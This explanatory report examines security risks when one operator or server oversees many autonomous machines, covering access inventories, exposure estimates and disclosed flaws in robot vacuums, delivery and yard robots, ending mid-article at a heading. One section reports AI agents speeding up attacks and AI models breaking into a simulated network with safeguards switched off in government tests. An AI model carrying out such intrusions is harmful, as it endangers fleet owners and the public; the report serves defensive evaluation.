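# Security and privacy risks when one operator oversees many autonomous machines

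## How one person comes to oversee many machines

Robotaxis, delivery drones, pavement robots and some household robots do most of their work with nobody at the controls. Their companies still need to see where the machines are, help any that get stuck, stop any that go wrong and send new software to all of them, commonly from a central point. A fleet is a set of machines managed through the same central system. The fleet company is the organisation that runs the fleet, and the operator is the person on duty who oversees the machines.

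The idea is older than self-driving cars. Engineers who steered machines over long distances found that the work took longer as the delay grew, because the operator would make a small movement, wait to see the result and then correct it. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced supervisory control, in which the person sends a general instruction and the machine carries out the small steps itself. This gets around the delay, but it also leaves the person with little to do for much of the time, so they can look after a second machine and eventually many more.

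### One request, from car to console and back

Suppose a power cut has put out the traffic lights at a junction, and a robotaxi carrying a passenger pulls up to it. Its software detects the dead signal and the cross traffic, classifies the situation as unclear, and sends a request for help to the fleet company.

That message passes through five parts of a system that is much the same whether the machines drive or fly. The first is the machine, in this case the car with its cameras, other sensors and onboard computer. The second is the link, a mobile-phone connection (in other fleets a radio or satellite channel) between the car and the central server. The central server is the third part. It consists of the computers through which all the machines report and receive instructions, and the fleet company often rents it from a cloud provider. The server finds a free operator and sends the request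 to the fourth part, that person's console, which is the screen and software an operator uses to see and instruct machines. The fifth part is the operator, who looks at the camera picture and answers that the car may go when the crossing is clear. The answer travels back by the same route.

Seven companies described their own versions of this in early 2026, in replies to questions from US senator Edward Markey. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks do not rely on a human response to stay safe. If nobody responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A machine's fallback behaviour is what it does by itself when it loses contact or cannot proceed.

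Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, wrote in its reply to the senator that its server matches a request only with an assistant who is free and has trained for that kind of request. The median one-way signal delay between a car and an assistance centre is about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The whole exchange, including the assistant's time to look and decide, takes seconds. Waymo says the car keeps control throughout and can reject the advice. In the vast majority of cases, the car's software settles the question before the assistant answers.

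That last check is an incomplete safeguard. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Some fleets have no operator. A robot vacuum cleaner may take orders only from its owner, through a phone app. But the app and the vacuum cleaner often have no direct connection. Both connect to the maker's server, which relays the owner's commands and delivers new software. Through that server, the maker can also send instructions to the machine and to every other vacuum cleaner of that make. A buyer who asks only whether anyone is monitoring the machine may correctly be told that nobody is, and not learn about the maker's access.

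### Advising, driving and watching

In remote assistance, a person advises or confirms while the machine controls its own movement. The answer about the dark traffic light was an example. In remote driving, a person directly controls the machine's movement from a distance. In monitoring, a person only watches positions, battery levels and alarms, without instructing the machine.

Company practice does not divide so neatly. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors its whole fleet and also gives guidance when a car requests it. Waymo objects to the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole journey. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's assistants do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles; they answer one request and return to a pool. Aurora uses the word "dispatch" for its own assistants, but it means the office that advises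 human truck drivers.

The distinction between advising and driving is also not always clear. Tesla's operators normally advise, but as a last resort they may take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, for instance to get it out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to arrive. They can also unlock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination, which can affect passengers even though none of these commands steers the car. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but a specially trained assistant can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, to clear a fast lane. As of February 2026, staff had used the tool only in training. No one can remotely steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's trucks.

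An operator's job title matters less for security than the instructions the machine will accept. An intruder with access to an Aurora assistant's account could send a truck bad advice. At a company that allows remote driving, an intruder with a similar account might be able to move a vehicle, within whatever limits the vehicle enforces.

### How many machines to a person

Waymo is the clearest case because it has published both the size of its fleet and the number of assistants on duty. On 17 February 2026, it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and 3,000 cars, or roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a fleet of 4,000 in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects software improvements to keep reducing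 requests per mile, so the actual number may well be lower, with more cars per assistant.

At Waymo, requests go to whichever remote assistant is free, so the ratio of one assistant to 43 cars does not mean that each assistant has a set of 43 cars. Some of the cars will also be charging or parked at any moment. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the 70 assistants as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, which makes the ratio easy to misread. Outsiders also cannot work out how busy the assistants are, since the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in.

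The ratio measures staffing. A security lead needs a different number, the reach of an account, which is how many machines somebody could affect by taking it over. Servers and suppliers have a reach in the same sense. With a shared pool, an assistant who handles one car at a time might have an account that works on any car in the fleet. That depends on the limits the fleet company sets on its server, which can't be determined from staffing figures.

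Regulators limit how many drones one pilot may oversee. An Australian approval allows up to 50 delivery drones in the air at once, more than three times the earlier limit, according to the delivery company Wing. *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion* (Warwick) reports the same figure. In the United States, a pilot needs a waiver to fly several small drones at once. The *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, also allowed Wing 50 drones per pilot, but only from May to August 2025 and only in places closed to everyone outside the operation. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) allows the drone company Manna ten drones per pilot until August 2029, but forbids it to carry other people's goods for payment on those flights. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that a general US rule for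 drones flying out of their pilot's sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

Military researchers have gone much further in trials. From 2017, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET that sent swarms of small flying and wheeled robots into mock towns. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the sixth and last exercise, which involved more than 300 machines from two teams. One OFFSET operator directed 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones, according to Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*. The operator handled them as a group. Oregon State University, whose researchers took part in the programme, compares the job to that of an American football quarterback, because the commander picks a prepared play and makes small adjustments while the robots work out their own movements.

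Those researchers also measured the commanders' workload. Commanders reported it every ten minutes, and in the final exercise an algorithm estimated it continuously from body sensor data. The estimate frequently crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time, but the commanders still completed their missions. The commanders were trained and worked on military training sites, and Julie Adams, one of the project's leaders, called the work a first step towards the data that a delivery service would need.

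They also had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by one of the OFFSET teams, lists five human roles: a commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who looks after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set the plan and did not directly command the robots. So when a fleet company quotes one operator to a hundred machines, it is worth asking who else is on shift and what their accounts can do.

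### Why companies centralise

The first reason is cost, since a driverless car that needed its own full-time remote helper would not save any wages. Adams makes the same point about delivery drones, which make business sense at scale, and scale requires one person to be responsible for very large numbers of them. Pooling assistants also provides cover when a site goes down. Waymo spreads its assistants over four sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and can move work from one to another.

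When one car in a fleet meets a badly parked lorry, the recording can also help train the software in every car, whereas a human driver who works out how to get round it keeps that lesson to themselves. For this reason Motional, another of the companies that replied to Markey, uses plans that its assistants have reviewed in training. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. This is a large change in what the cars need help with, but the percentages do not show how far the total number of interactions fell.

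The third reason is that the company can correct faults quickly, using the same channel in the other direction. Once engineers have fixed a fault, the central server can send the fix to all the machines, so the company does not have to call in thousands of vehicles or wait for thousands of owners to act.

Ukraine's Mission Control shows that there can be strong reasons to pool drone data even when every drone keeps its own crew. Ukraine launched the application in early 2026 to cover the planning, execution and reporting of all its drone operations. It is part of DELTA, the military's wider battlefield system. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*, reports that crews enter the drone type, launch location, route and task, and commanders see which crews, drones and tactics are working. The entries also feed a points scheme that gives the best units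 priority for new equipment. Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, argued that the enemy will get hold of any technology Ukraine has, so the advantage lies in quickly finding out what works and spreading it.

A single system that holds launch locations and routes for a whole country's drone crews is a much more valuable target for spies than paper reports scattered among many units, which would reveal a few launch sites at a time. False entries in the system could also mislead commanders far from the unit concerned.

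### What one fault can reach

In a civilian fleet, a careless driver endangers one car and whatever is near it, but a faulty software release puts the same fault into every car if the server sends it everywhere at once. Shared permissions and shared staff can also expose many machines, because one administrator's account may cover machines in several cities, and an assistant who has been bribed or tricked may receive requests from any of them.

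Regulators have begun to require safeguards against one failure affecting several drones. The FAA's waivers for Wing and Manna both require the pilot to ensure that the failure of an individual system does not disturb any other drone. Each drone must also carry an independent flight termination system, which lets it make a safe recovery manoeuvre if the command and control system fails. The second condition is more relevant here because it provides for failures in the system the drones share.

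Security specialists classify possible harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with a reason to see information can see it, so only those who need the robotaxi's camera images can view them. Integrity means that information and instructions arrive unaltered from their rightful sender, so the car receives the answer the operator gave and runs the software the company released. Availability means that the system works when somebody needs it, so a car requesting help at a dark junction can reach an operator through a working link and server.

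Two kinds of check protect all of this, and people often confuse them. Authentication is checking who or what is connecting, and authorisation is checking what that person or machine is allowed to see or do. A hotel receptionist authenticates a guest by looking at their passport. The key card then authorises the guest to open the front door, their own room and perhaps the gym, until noon on Sunday. Either check can fail without the other. If the receptionist examines every passport carefully but gives each guest a master key, authorisation has failed.

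Fleets need to authenticate both people and machines and limit what each is authorized to do. Waymo says its assistants log in on company devices with a hardware-backed second proof of identity. It says each account can use only the functions its holder has passed training for, and that assistants have no access to the systems that enforce this limit. The cars and the company's support systems also verify each other before they exchange anything, according to Waymo. If an attacker gets into an assistant's account, the damage depends on what that account is allowed to do. An account that can only answer one kind of question would let the attacker do less than one that can send a path to any car in the fleet.

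## Listing who can command, change or watch the fleet

A fleet company can limit an account only if it knows the account exists, so its first job is to list everyone who has power over the machines. Besides the operators, their supervisors and the company's engineers, the list usually includes the maker of the machines, software suppliers, the cloud provider that hosts the central server, repair workshops, and public officials who can order vehicles off a street.

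Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, suggest that before choosing any protection, an organisation should settle what it wants to protect, from whom, and what damage could follow. The things to protect may be abstract, such as privacy, reputation or the ability to keep working. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, likewise tells organisations to assess threats before they put a drone into service. Listing who can command, change or watch the fleet helps an organisation work out what damage could follow.

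### Six powers to record

The inventory shows whether each party can see a machine's data, advise it, move it, stop it, update it or erase its records. Seeing covers camera pictures, positions and logs. Advising means remote assistance, and moving means remote driving. Stopping covers any command that takes a machine out of service. Updating means changing the machine's software or settings. Erasing records matters because someone who can delete the logs can hide how they used the other five powers.

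Waymo gives the power to make a stopped car creep forward to a separate Event Response Team in the United States, which handles crashes and safety incidents, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's remote staff therefore need two rows in the inventory. At Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots on American pavements, the same operators watch multiple camera feeds and can guide a robot with a game controller, according to Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’*.

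Serve also uses a remote-operation platform from DriveU.auto, an Israeli company, according to The Robot Report. Commands to the robots therefore pass through another firm's software. This doesn't necessarily mean DriveU.auto's staff can watch or steer the robots. The inventory should record whether they can, based on the contract and the system's settings.

Officials can have power over a fleet without an account. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials mark an area on a map and tell a company to keep its vehicles out of it. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. First responders must also have access to a manual override on the vehicle itself, which affects only that vehicle. A message can clear a whole neighbourhood,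 so the company needs a reliable way to confirm that an official sent it.

Suppose a company has 500 delivery robots spread evenly over ten city districts. Its security lead might make a list like this one, in which the figures are also invented.

| Party | See | Advise | Move | Stop | Update | Erase records | Robots within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 50 |
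| Shift supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 500 |
| Company engineer | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 500 |
| Maker of the robots | Fault data | No | No | Indirectly | Yes | No | 500 |
| Remote-driving software supplier | Yes | No | During support calls | During support calls | Its own software | No | 500 |
| Cloud host | Depends on encryption | No | No | Indirectly | No | Yes | 500 |
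| Repair shop | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| City emergency official | No | No | By request | By request | No | No | 50 |

The entries that are neither yes nor no deserve the most attention. The cloud host has no stop button, but switching off the central server would put all the robots into their fallback behaviour at about the same time. Whether the host can see the recordings depends on who holds the encryption keys. The maker has no stop button either, but it could send an update that left the robots unable to move. Anyone who can replace a machine's software may be able to give themselves the other powers over it, so a "yes" under "Update" can matter more than several under the other headings.

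In the engineer's row, one account can change the software on all 500 robots and then delete the evidence. The company could preserve the evidence fairly cheaply by copying its logs to a store that no engineer has permission to alter.

### Reach and machine-hours

The last column of the table gives each party's reach, which takes no account of time. An intruder whom the company shuts out after ten minutes has had much less opportunity than one who stays for a week, and multiplying the two quantities gives a rough measure of the difference:

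machine-hours exposed = reach × hours until access is cut

Suppose an intruder takes over the shift supervisor's account at noon, the company notices at four o'clock, and cutting the access takes another two hours. All 500 robots are exposed for six hours, a total of 3,000 machine-hours. An operator's account, which works on only 50 robots, would have exposed 300 machine-hours over the same period. Exposure starts when the intruder gets in, which the company won't know at the time, so a planning estimate has to allow for slow detection as well as slow response.

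The company can reduce the exposure by dividing the fleet into groups, which limits each account's reach, or by acting faster. Cutting the supervisor's access after one hour would have limited the exposure to 500 machine-hours. Small accounts that nobody is watching can also create a large exposure. If the repair shop's contract ends but its login, which works on eight robots, stays valid for another 30 days, the exposure is 5,760 machine-hours, nearly twice the figure for the supervisor's account. Exposure also rises in proportion to fleet size. Serve had plans for up to 2,000 robots on the Uber Eats platform, and six hours' access to all of them would expose 12,000 machine-hours.

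Machine-hours suit harms that build up over time, such as a stranger watching the cameras, but they are a poor measure of sudden ones. If someone sends a stop command to every robot at once, most of the damage happens in the first minute, so reach alone is a better measure. Machine-hours also count an hour of looking at battery levels the same as an hour of remote driving, so each figure should be listed with the powers that go with it.

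### What Oslo found in its buses

The robot maker in the table has standing access, a maker's or supplier's lasting ability to connect to machines it has sold. This access lets the maker diagnose and repair faults remotely, but the buyer may not know everything else it allows.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the neighbouring county of Akershus, tested two electric buses at an isolated site inside a mountain, according to its *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Bus-News reports that a threat intelligence specialist from the telecoms group Telenor helped with the tests.

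The VDL bus cannot receive software remotely, so the testers had little to examine. The Yutong bus can receive it, and its maker has direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics. Ruter found that a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, led to the control system for the battery and power supply, and concluded that the maker could "in theory" stop a bus or put it out of action. The bus's cameras had no internet connection, so nobody could use them to watch passengers remotely. The experts also found weaknesses in an update platform from another Chinese company, whose clients include Yutong. They reported the weaknesses, and the company has dealt with them.

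Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the unit that communicates with the outside world has no physical connection to safety-critical systems such as steering, propulsion and braking. It said updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions and require the bus company's explicit approval. It added that data from buses in the EU stays on Amazon's servers in Frankfurt and that Yutong uses it only for maintenance and improving performance.

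These accounts conflict. Ruter's should count for more, because Ruter examined an actual bus and describes a path to its battery and power supply, while Yutong described its products in general terms. Yutong's reply, as Sustainable Bus reports it, doesn't mention the battery, which an electric bus needs to run. But Ruter does not report having stopped a bus this way, and it produced no evidence that Yutong or anyone else had ever used the connection to interfere with a bus. Fortune (2025) opened its report by saying that the test showed the maker could turn the buses off remotely, which is stronger than Ruter's own wording.

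A buyer's control over updates depends on where the approval that Yutong mentions takes place. If the maker's server asks for permission and then sends the update, the buyer has to trust the maker to keep asking, and anyone who breaks into that server could send an update without asking. If the vehicle rejects software that the buyer has not approved, the buyer has real control. Ruter is developing its own firewalls and a way to delay signals to the bus, so that its staff can inspect an update before it arrives. This is feasible because the bus has a single route between its critical systems and the outside world. Ruter expects later models, with more driver support and more connections between their systems, to be harder to isolate, and wants to act before they arrive.

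In Ruter's inventory, the maker's row would read "diagnostics only" under "See", "yes" under "Update" and "possible, disputed by the maker" under "Stop". The update platform would need its own row, since it also serves other clients and its reach could extend beyond Yutong. Sustainable Bus notes that new buses in general come with remote updates, including the Mercedes eIntouro, so a ban on Chinese vehicles would change who holds the standing access without removing it.

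### Who might want to get in

Criminals mostly want money. Sheh and colleagues note that ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data or systems until it pays, threatens anyone attackers expect to pay. A delivery company whose robots have all stopped loses income every hour, so the power to stop machines or erase records is probably the most valuable to criminals.

An intelligence service may care more about watching a fleet than controlling it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that drone pictures can carry times and coordinates that reveal what an organisation is doing and where. It says an intruder who compromises a drone might also learn the operator's location and the secrets the drone uses to prove its identity. A state may also have legal power over people and companies on its territory. This is one reason US politicians have objected to Waymo's use of assistants in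 the Philippines, who make up half of its remote assistance workforce. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that foreign laws may apply to overseas centres instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. Its report describes no case of an overseas assistant misusing access.

Insiders are a harder case because an employee with a valid account, or a former employee whose account still works, passes every authentication check. Narrow permissions restrain them, as does a record of their actions that they can't delete.

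Some intruders mean no harm. One owner of a DJI robot vacuum cleaner, trying to control it in a new way, found that the maker's server also gave access to other people's machines. Others want publicity for a cause or enjoy causing disruption, and may not care whose machines they disrupt. Sheh and colleagues also describe attackers who want only to reach another system through the fleet. For example, a police drone connected to the emergency dispatch system may be the least protected way into that system.

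Company assurances tend to cover only some kinds of access to a fleet. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that nobody can hack into one of its cars and drive it remotely. His assurance doesn't cover whether an intruder could see through the car's cameras, send it bad advice or change its software.

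### What AI does to the cost of an intrusion

Attackers used to need time and some expertise to search an organisation's systems for a weak point. They can now hand much of that search to AI agents, programs that carry out a long series of steps with little supervision. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects this to let attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but does not expect their goals to change much (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

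Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match that year's advances in AI. Two months later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using one of the tools involved. According to the agency's explanation in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attacks exploit old weaknesses, but AI agents search exhaustively, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run. Attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

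Prices vary widely between models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far a model can get through a simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder reports that a run of a fixed length cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. The cheaper run did not necessarily get as far. On this test, downloadable models were about seven months behind the best closed ones.

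On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

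Robot fleets have a company network behind them, with the engineers' accounts and the server that sends out updates, so a fleet company can no longer count on being too small or obscure to be attacked. According to the NCSC, current attack tools are easy to detect, though this may not last, and established good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen.

Defenders can use the same kind of software to check their own systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI's teams used AI models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of the institute's research platform, and found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI says nobody had noticed it before. Since an institute that studies hacking had a flaw like this in its own permissions, a delivery company should expect to find a few in its own.

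### Where the list goes wrong

Most companies would draw up the inventory from an organisation chart and a folder of contracts. Those documents list the people who should have access, but they leave out access that somebody set up for a good reason and then forgot.

Test accounts are a common example. While setting up the system, the invented company's engineers may have made an account that could do everything to every robot, because that was quicker than working out the right permissions. The account stayed active after the project ended. Nobody is responsible for it, so nobody notices when it is used at three in the morning. Its reach is all 500 robots, and it could be years before somebody cuts it off. AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and Martin's September report says that in most cases they got in by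 basic means, including reusing exposed login details.

Supplier logins have similar problems. A software firm's support team may share a single login, so the fleet company sees one name and doesn't know how many people use it or when one of them leaves the firm. The supplier may also have its own suppliers, such as the update platform behind Yutong's buses, which a bus company would not find in its contract with the maker.

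When robots are sold, both the buyer and the seller can end up with access they shouldn't have. Suppose the delivery company sells 40 old robots to a university. If it doesn't cancel their credentials, each robot can still prove to the central server that it belongs to the fleet, and the university, or whoever buys the robots next, holds 40 working keys. If the university never moves the robots to its own system, the delivery company's operators may still be able to see the campus through the robots' cameras.

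A security lead can catch many of these errors by comparing the list with the server's records. The server can show every account that can log in and when it was last used, and each account should match a named person or supplier on the list. It can also show every machine whose credentials it still accepts. If it accepts 540 and the company owns 500 robots, someone needs to find the other 40. Neither check will reveal a connection that bypasses the fleet company's server, as the Yutong bus's mobile link to its maker did. To find such connections, the company has to ask the maker and then, as Ruter did, put one of its own machines somewhere isolated to see what it tries to contact.

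## Checking permissions on the central server

Once every account is on the list, the security lead needs to check whether the server limits each account to its own machines. In February 2026, a man tinkering with his vacuum cleaner discovered that its maker's server did not enforce this limit.

### One owner and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to use a PlayStation controller to steer his DJI Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a microphone. With the help of an AI coding assistant, he wrote an app to connect to DJI's server. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, the app identified itself with his own Romo's credentials, and the server gave him access to about 7,000 Romos.

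Azdoufal said he could drive these machines and look and listen through them, which he had tested with a friend. He could also work out roughly where each one was and watch it map the home it was cleaning.

On Tuesday 10 February, Azdoufal showed The Verge's Sean Hollister what he could still reach. In nine minutes his laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages, with details such as which room a machine was cleaning and what obstacles it had met. One of Hollister's colleagues was reviewing a Romo in another country. Using only its serial number, Azdoufal saw that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and obtained an accurate floor plan of the house.

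He could not drive that machine or use its camera or microphone, because DJI had already blocked that access after he and The Verge reported the fault. The demonstration confirmed that he could track a stranger's vacuum cleaner around a house. The evidence that he could have watched strangers through its camera is his own account and DJI's admission that unauthorised access to live video was possible in theory.

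News reports differ on the number of machines. The laptop had listed 6,700 after nine minutes, which most reports round up to 7,000. TechSpot's figure of more than 10,000 includes DJI's portable power stations, which report to the same servers. All these figures count devices he could reach, and he did not open thousands of cameras.

### Two accounts of the repair

DJI says it found the fault during an internal review in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. Azdoufal does not believe DJI found it first, and neither side has published evidence that would settle the question. The retailer Galaxus says DJI responded to the report within 24 hours. Azdoufal complained that the company never answered his emails and sent only robotic direct messages.

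DJI released a patch on 8 February, and on the 10th it told The Verge that it had resolved the issue the week before. Azdoufal gave his demonstration about half an hour after that statement arrived. DJI then explained that the patch had not reached all its servers and that it had completed a second update on the 10th. By the next morning Azdoufal's app could not reach any machine, including his own.

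DJI thought it had closed the gap, but 6,700 machines were still visible during the two days between the updates, which amounts to about 320,000 machine-hours of possible exposure. Actual intrusion was probably far smaller. DJI said that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". A month later, DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* reported no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, but DJI did not explain the exceptions in either statement.

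Two other faults remained open after the repair. Azdoufal could watch the video from his own Romo without entering its PIN, and he had found a second weakness so serious that The Verge declined to describe it. DJI fixed the PIN fault by late February. In March, Hollister (2026) reported in *DJI will pay $30K to the man who accidentally hacked 7,000 Romo* that DJI was upgrading its whole system to fix the undisclosed weakness and expected to finish within a month. On the same day, DJI told customers in its post that its updates had fully resolved "the issue", which was true only of the original fault. DJI's later page on the Romo's security, *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, lists new tests and certificates but does not mention the system upgrade.

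### Why encryption did not help

The server authenticated the customer correctly, because his credentials were genuine. Authorisation failed because the server never checked whether the machines he asked about were his, so he could also access other customers' machines.

The Verge wrote that Azdoufal could read everything once he had connected to the server. DJI replied that the vacuum cleaners had always encrypted what they sent. Both were right, because encryption in transit protects a message only while it travels. The server decrypts each message on arrival, then sends it through another encrypted connection to anyone it treats as authorized, which included Azdoufal.

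The server's location did not protect the data either. DJI pointed out that it keeps Romo data on Amazon's servers in the United States, but Azdoufal was reading it from Spain. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, added that storing data on an American server does not stop DJI's employees in China from reading it. A buyer who had asked only whether DJI encrypted the data and where it stored the data would have been reassured, even though Azdoufal could read it.

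End-to-end encryption would have helped more. Only the robot and the owner's phone hold the keys, so the server passes on pictures it cannot read. DJI now advertises it for the Romo. A maker can also keep the data off its server. Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (2026) describes a local mode, due in the last quarter of 2026, that cuts the app's internet connection so photos and videos stay in the home. In this mode, the owner presumably can't check on the vacuum cleaner from work. A robotaxi company can't cut the connection because its remote assistants need to see the pictures, so it depends more heavily on the server's permission checks.

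The Romo held three security certificates in 2025, including the highest rating in a scheme run by the testing company UL Solutions, but they did not reveal the fault. DJI says they cover matters such as default passwords, software updates and the code on the device. A device can meet all these requirements while the server exposes its data. In 2026 the testing company TÜV SÜD found nothing above low risk in a newer Romo model and its app, but DJI doesn't say in its summary whether the testers also examined the server. Buyers should ask what any such test covered before relying on the result.

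### Robot waiters, robot dogs and lawnmowers

Six months before the Romo case, a researcher found the same failure at Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company that makes the robot waiter BellaBot. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) describes a server that checked whether a person had logged in, then let them send almost any customer's robot somewhere else or change its settings. The server lacked authorisation checks, although she called the problem a lack of authentication.

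A login was easy to get. She told The Register that someone could set up an account to try out a robot before buying, according to Briefly's *Chinese Pudu robots found open to hijacking*. The same summary puts Pudu's fleet at more than 100,000 robots, about 15 times the number of vacuum cleaners in the Romo case. Some of them carry medicines in hospitals. Her post describes what an intruder might have done with the robots but reports no case of this happening.

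She began reporting the fault to Pudu's sales, support and technical staff on 12 August 2025, and later emailed more than 50 employees. When nobody answered, she wrote to Pudu's customers, including a Japanese company with more than 7,000 restaurants. Pudu replied within 48 hours and repaired the fault two days later. She accused the company of ignoring her, then withdrew the accusation on 3 September after meeting its staff. She wrote that her early emails to sales and support had never reached the staff she met, and that they had started the repair as soon as they saw her report.

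Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, had two problems in 2025. The one that came to light in the spring involved a remote-access service run by another company. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree said hackers had obtained the management key for the service and used it to change data and programs on customers' robots. It said its newer models were unaffected. A server that accepts such a key makes no mistake about ownership, because the key is valid for every robot. The remedy is to give each robot its own key, or to keep the service switched off until a customer asks for help.

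The other problem, which researchers published in September, was in the robots themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that four models accepted the same built-in secret when someone set up their wireless connection. Anyone who knew it could take complete control of a robot within Bluetooth range, and the researchers said that an infected robot could then infect others nearby. This was a failure of authentication, because the shared secret could not distinguish owners from strangers. Unlike an attack through a server fault, this one had to start near a robot and would spread only between robots that were close together.

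The researchers, Andreas Makris and Finisterre, had contacted Unitree in May. Unitree stopped replying in July, and they published on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon. DJI and Pudu could fix their own servers without their customers doing anything, whereas Unitree had to update robots all over the world. That may explain some of the difference between the companies' responses, but not why Unitree stopped replying.

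Makris found a more dangerous case in May 2026. Yarbo makes yard robots of about 90 kilograms that mow grass or clear snow, and access to one gave access to all. He was tracking more than 11,000. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes how Makris, in Germany, drove a robot in California, with its blades switched off, onto a reporter who had agreed to lie on the ground. Makris also said that a remote command could release the robot's emergency stop after someone had pressed it. In a statement, Yarbo (2026) accepted that his main findings were accurate and that its first response had been inadequate.

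Researchers revealed these faults before anyone is known to have done serious harm with them, but that isn't always the case. In 2024, according to The Verge, intruders took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners, chased pets with them and shouted racist abuse through them.

### Does the server check ownership on every request?

Before acting on any request, the server should check whether the account has permission to take that action on that machine, and refuse if it finds none. This check has to happen on the server or the machine. Hiding a button in the phone app would not have stopped Azdoufal, because he had written his own app.

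An assessor can ask a company engineer to log in with an account that covers one test robot and request data from another. The server should refuse. The company should repeat this check automatically on every server whenever its software changes, since DJI's first patch missed some of its servers. Azdoufal could also reach a server DJI used to test software before release, so the check should include test servers, especially if they hold real customers' data.

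Operators in a commercial fleet work on machines that belong to their employer, so ownership alone can't determine what each operator may do. The company needs to give each person, program and machine only the permissions its job requires, a rule called least privilege. A server that assigns requests as Waymo's does could let a remote assistant's account see and advise only the car that asked for help, and withdraw that permission when the request closes. Someone who stole the account would then reach one car at a time, and only when a request came in, instead of a fleet of 4,000.

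Looking up a permission takes little computing. Most of the work is in keeping permissions correct through every sale, repair and change of shift, and many organisations don't have records that good. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, cites a survey in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their sensitive data was, though the survey comes from Thales, which sells security products. Adding checks to a system designed without them takes even more work. Yarbo needed more than one round of updates, and the second added authentication and authorisation controls to the channel between its robots and its server.

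Narrow permissions can also delay the response to an emergency. If one control centre loses power, operators in another city may have to take over its machines within minutes. The company can prepare wider permissions that a supervisor switches on and that expire after an hour or so, with an alert sent to someone outside the shift when they are switched on.

### Can one account list other people's machines?

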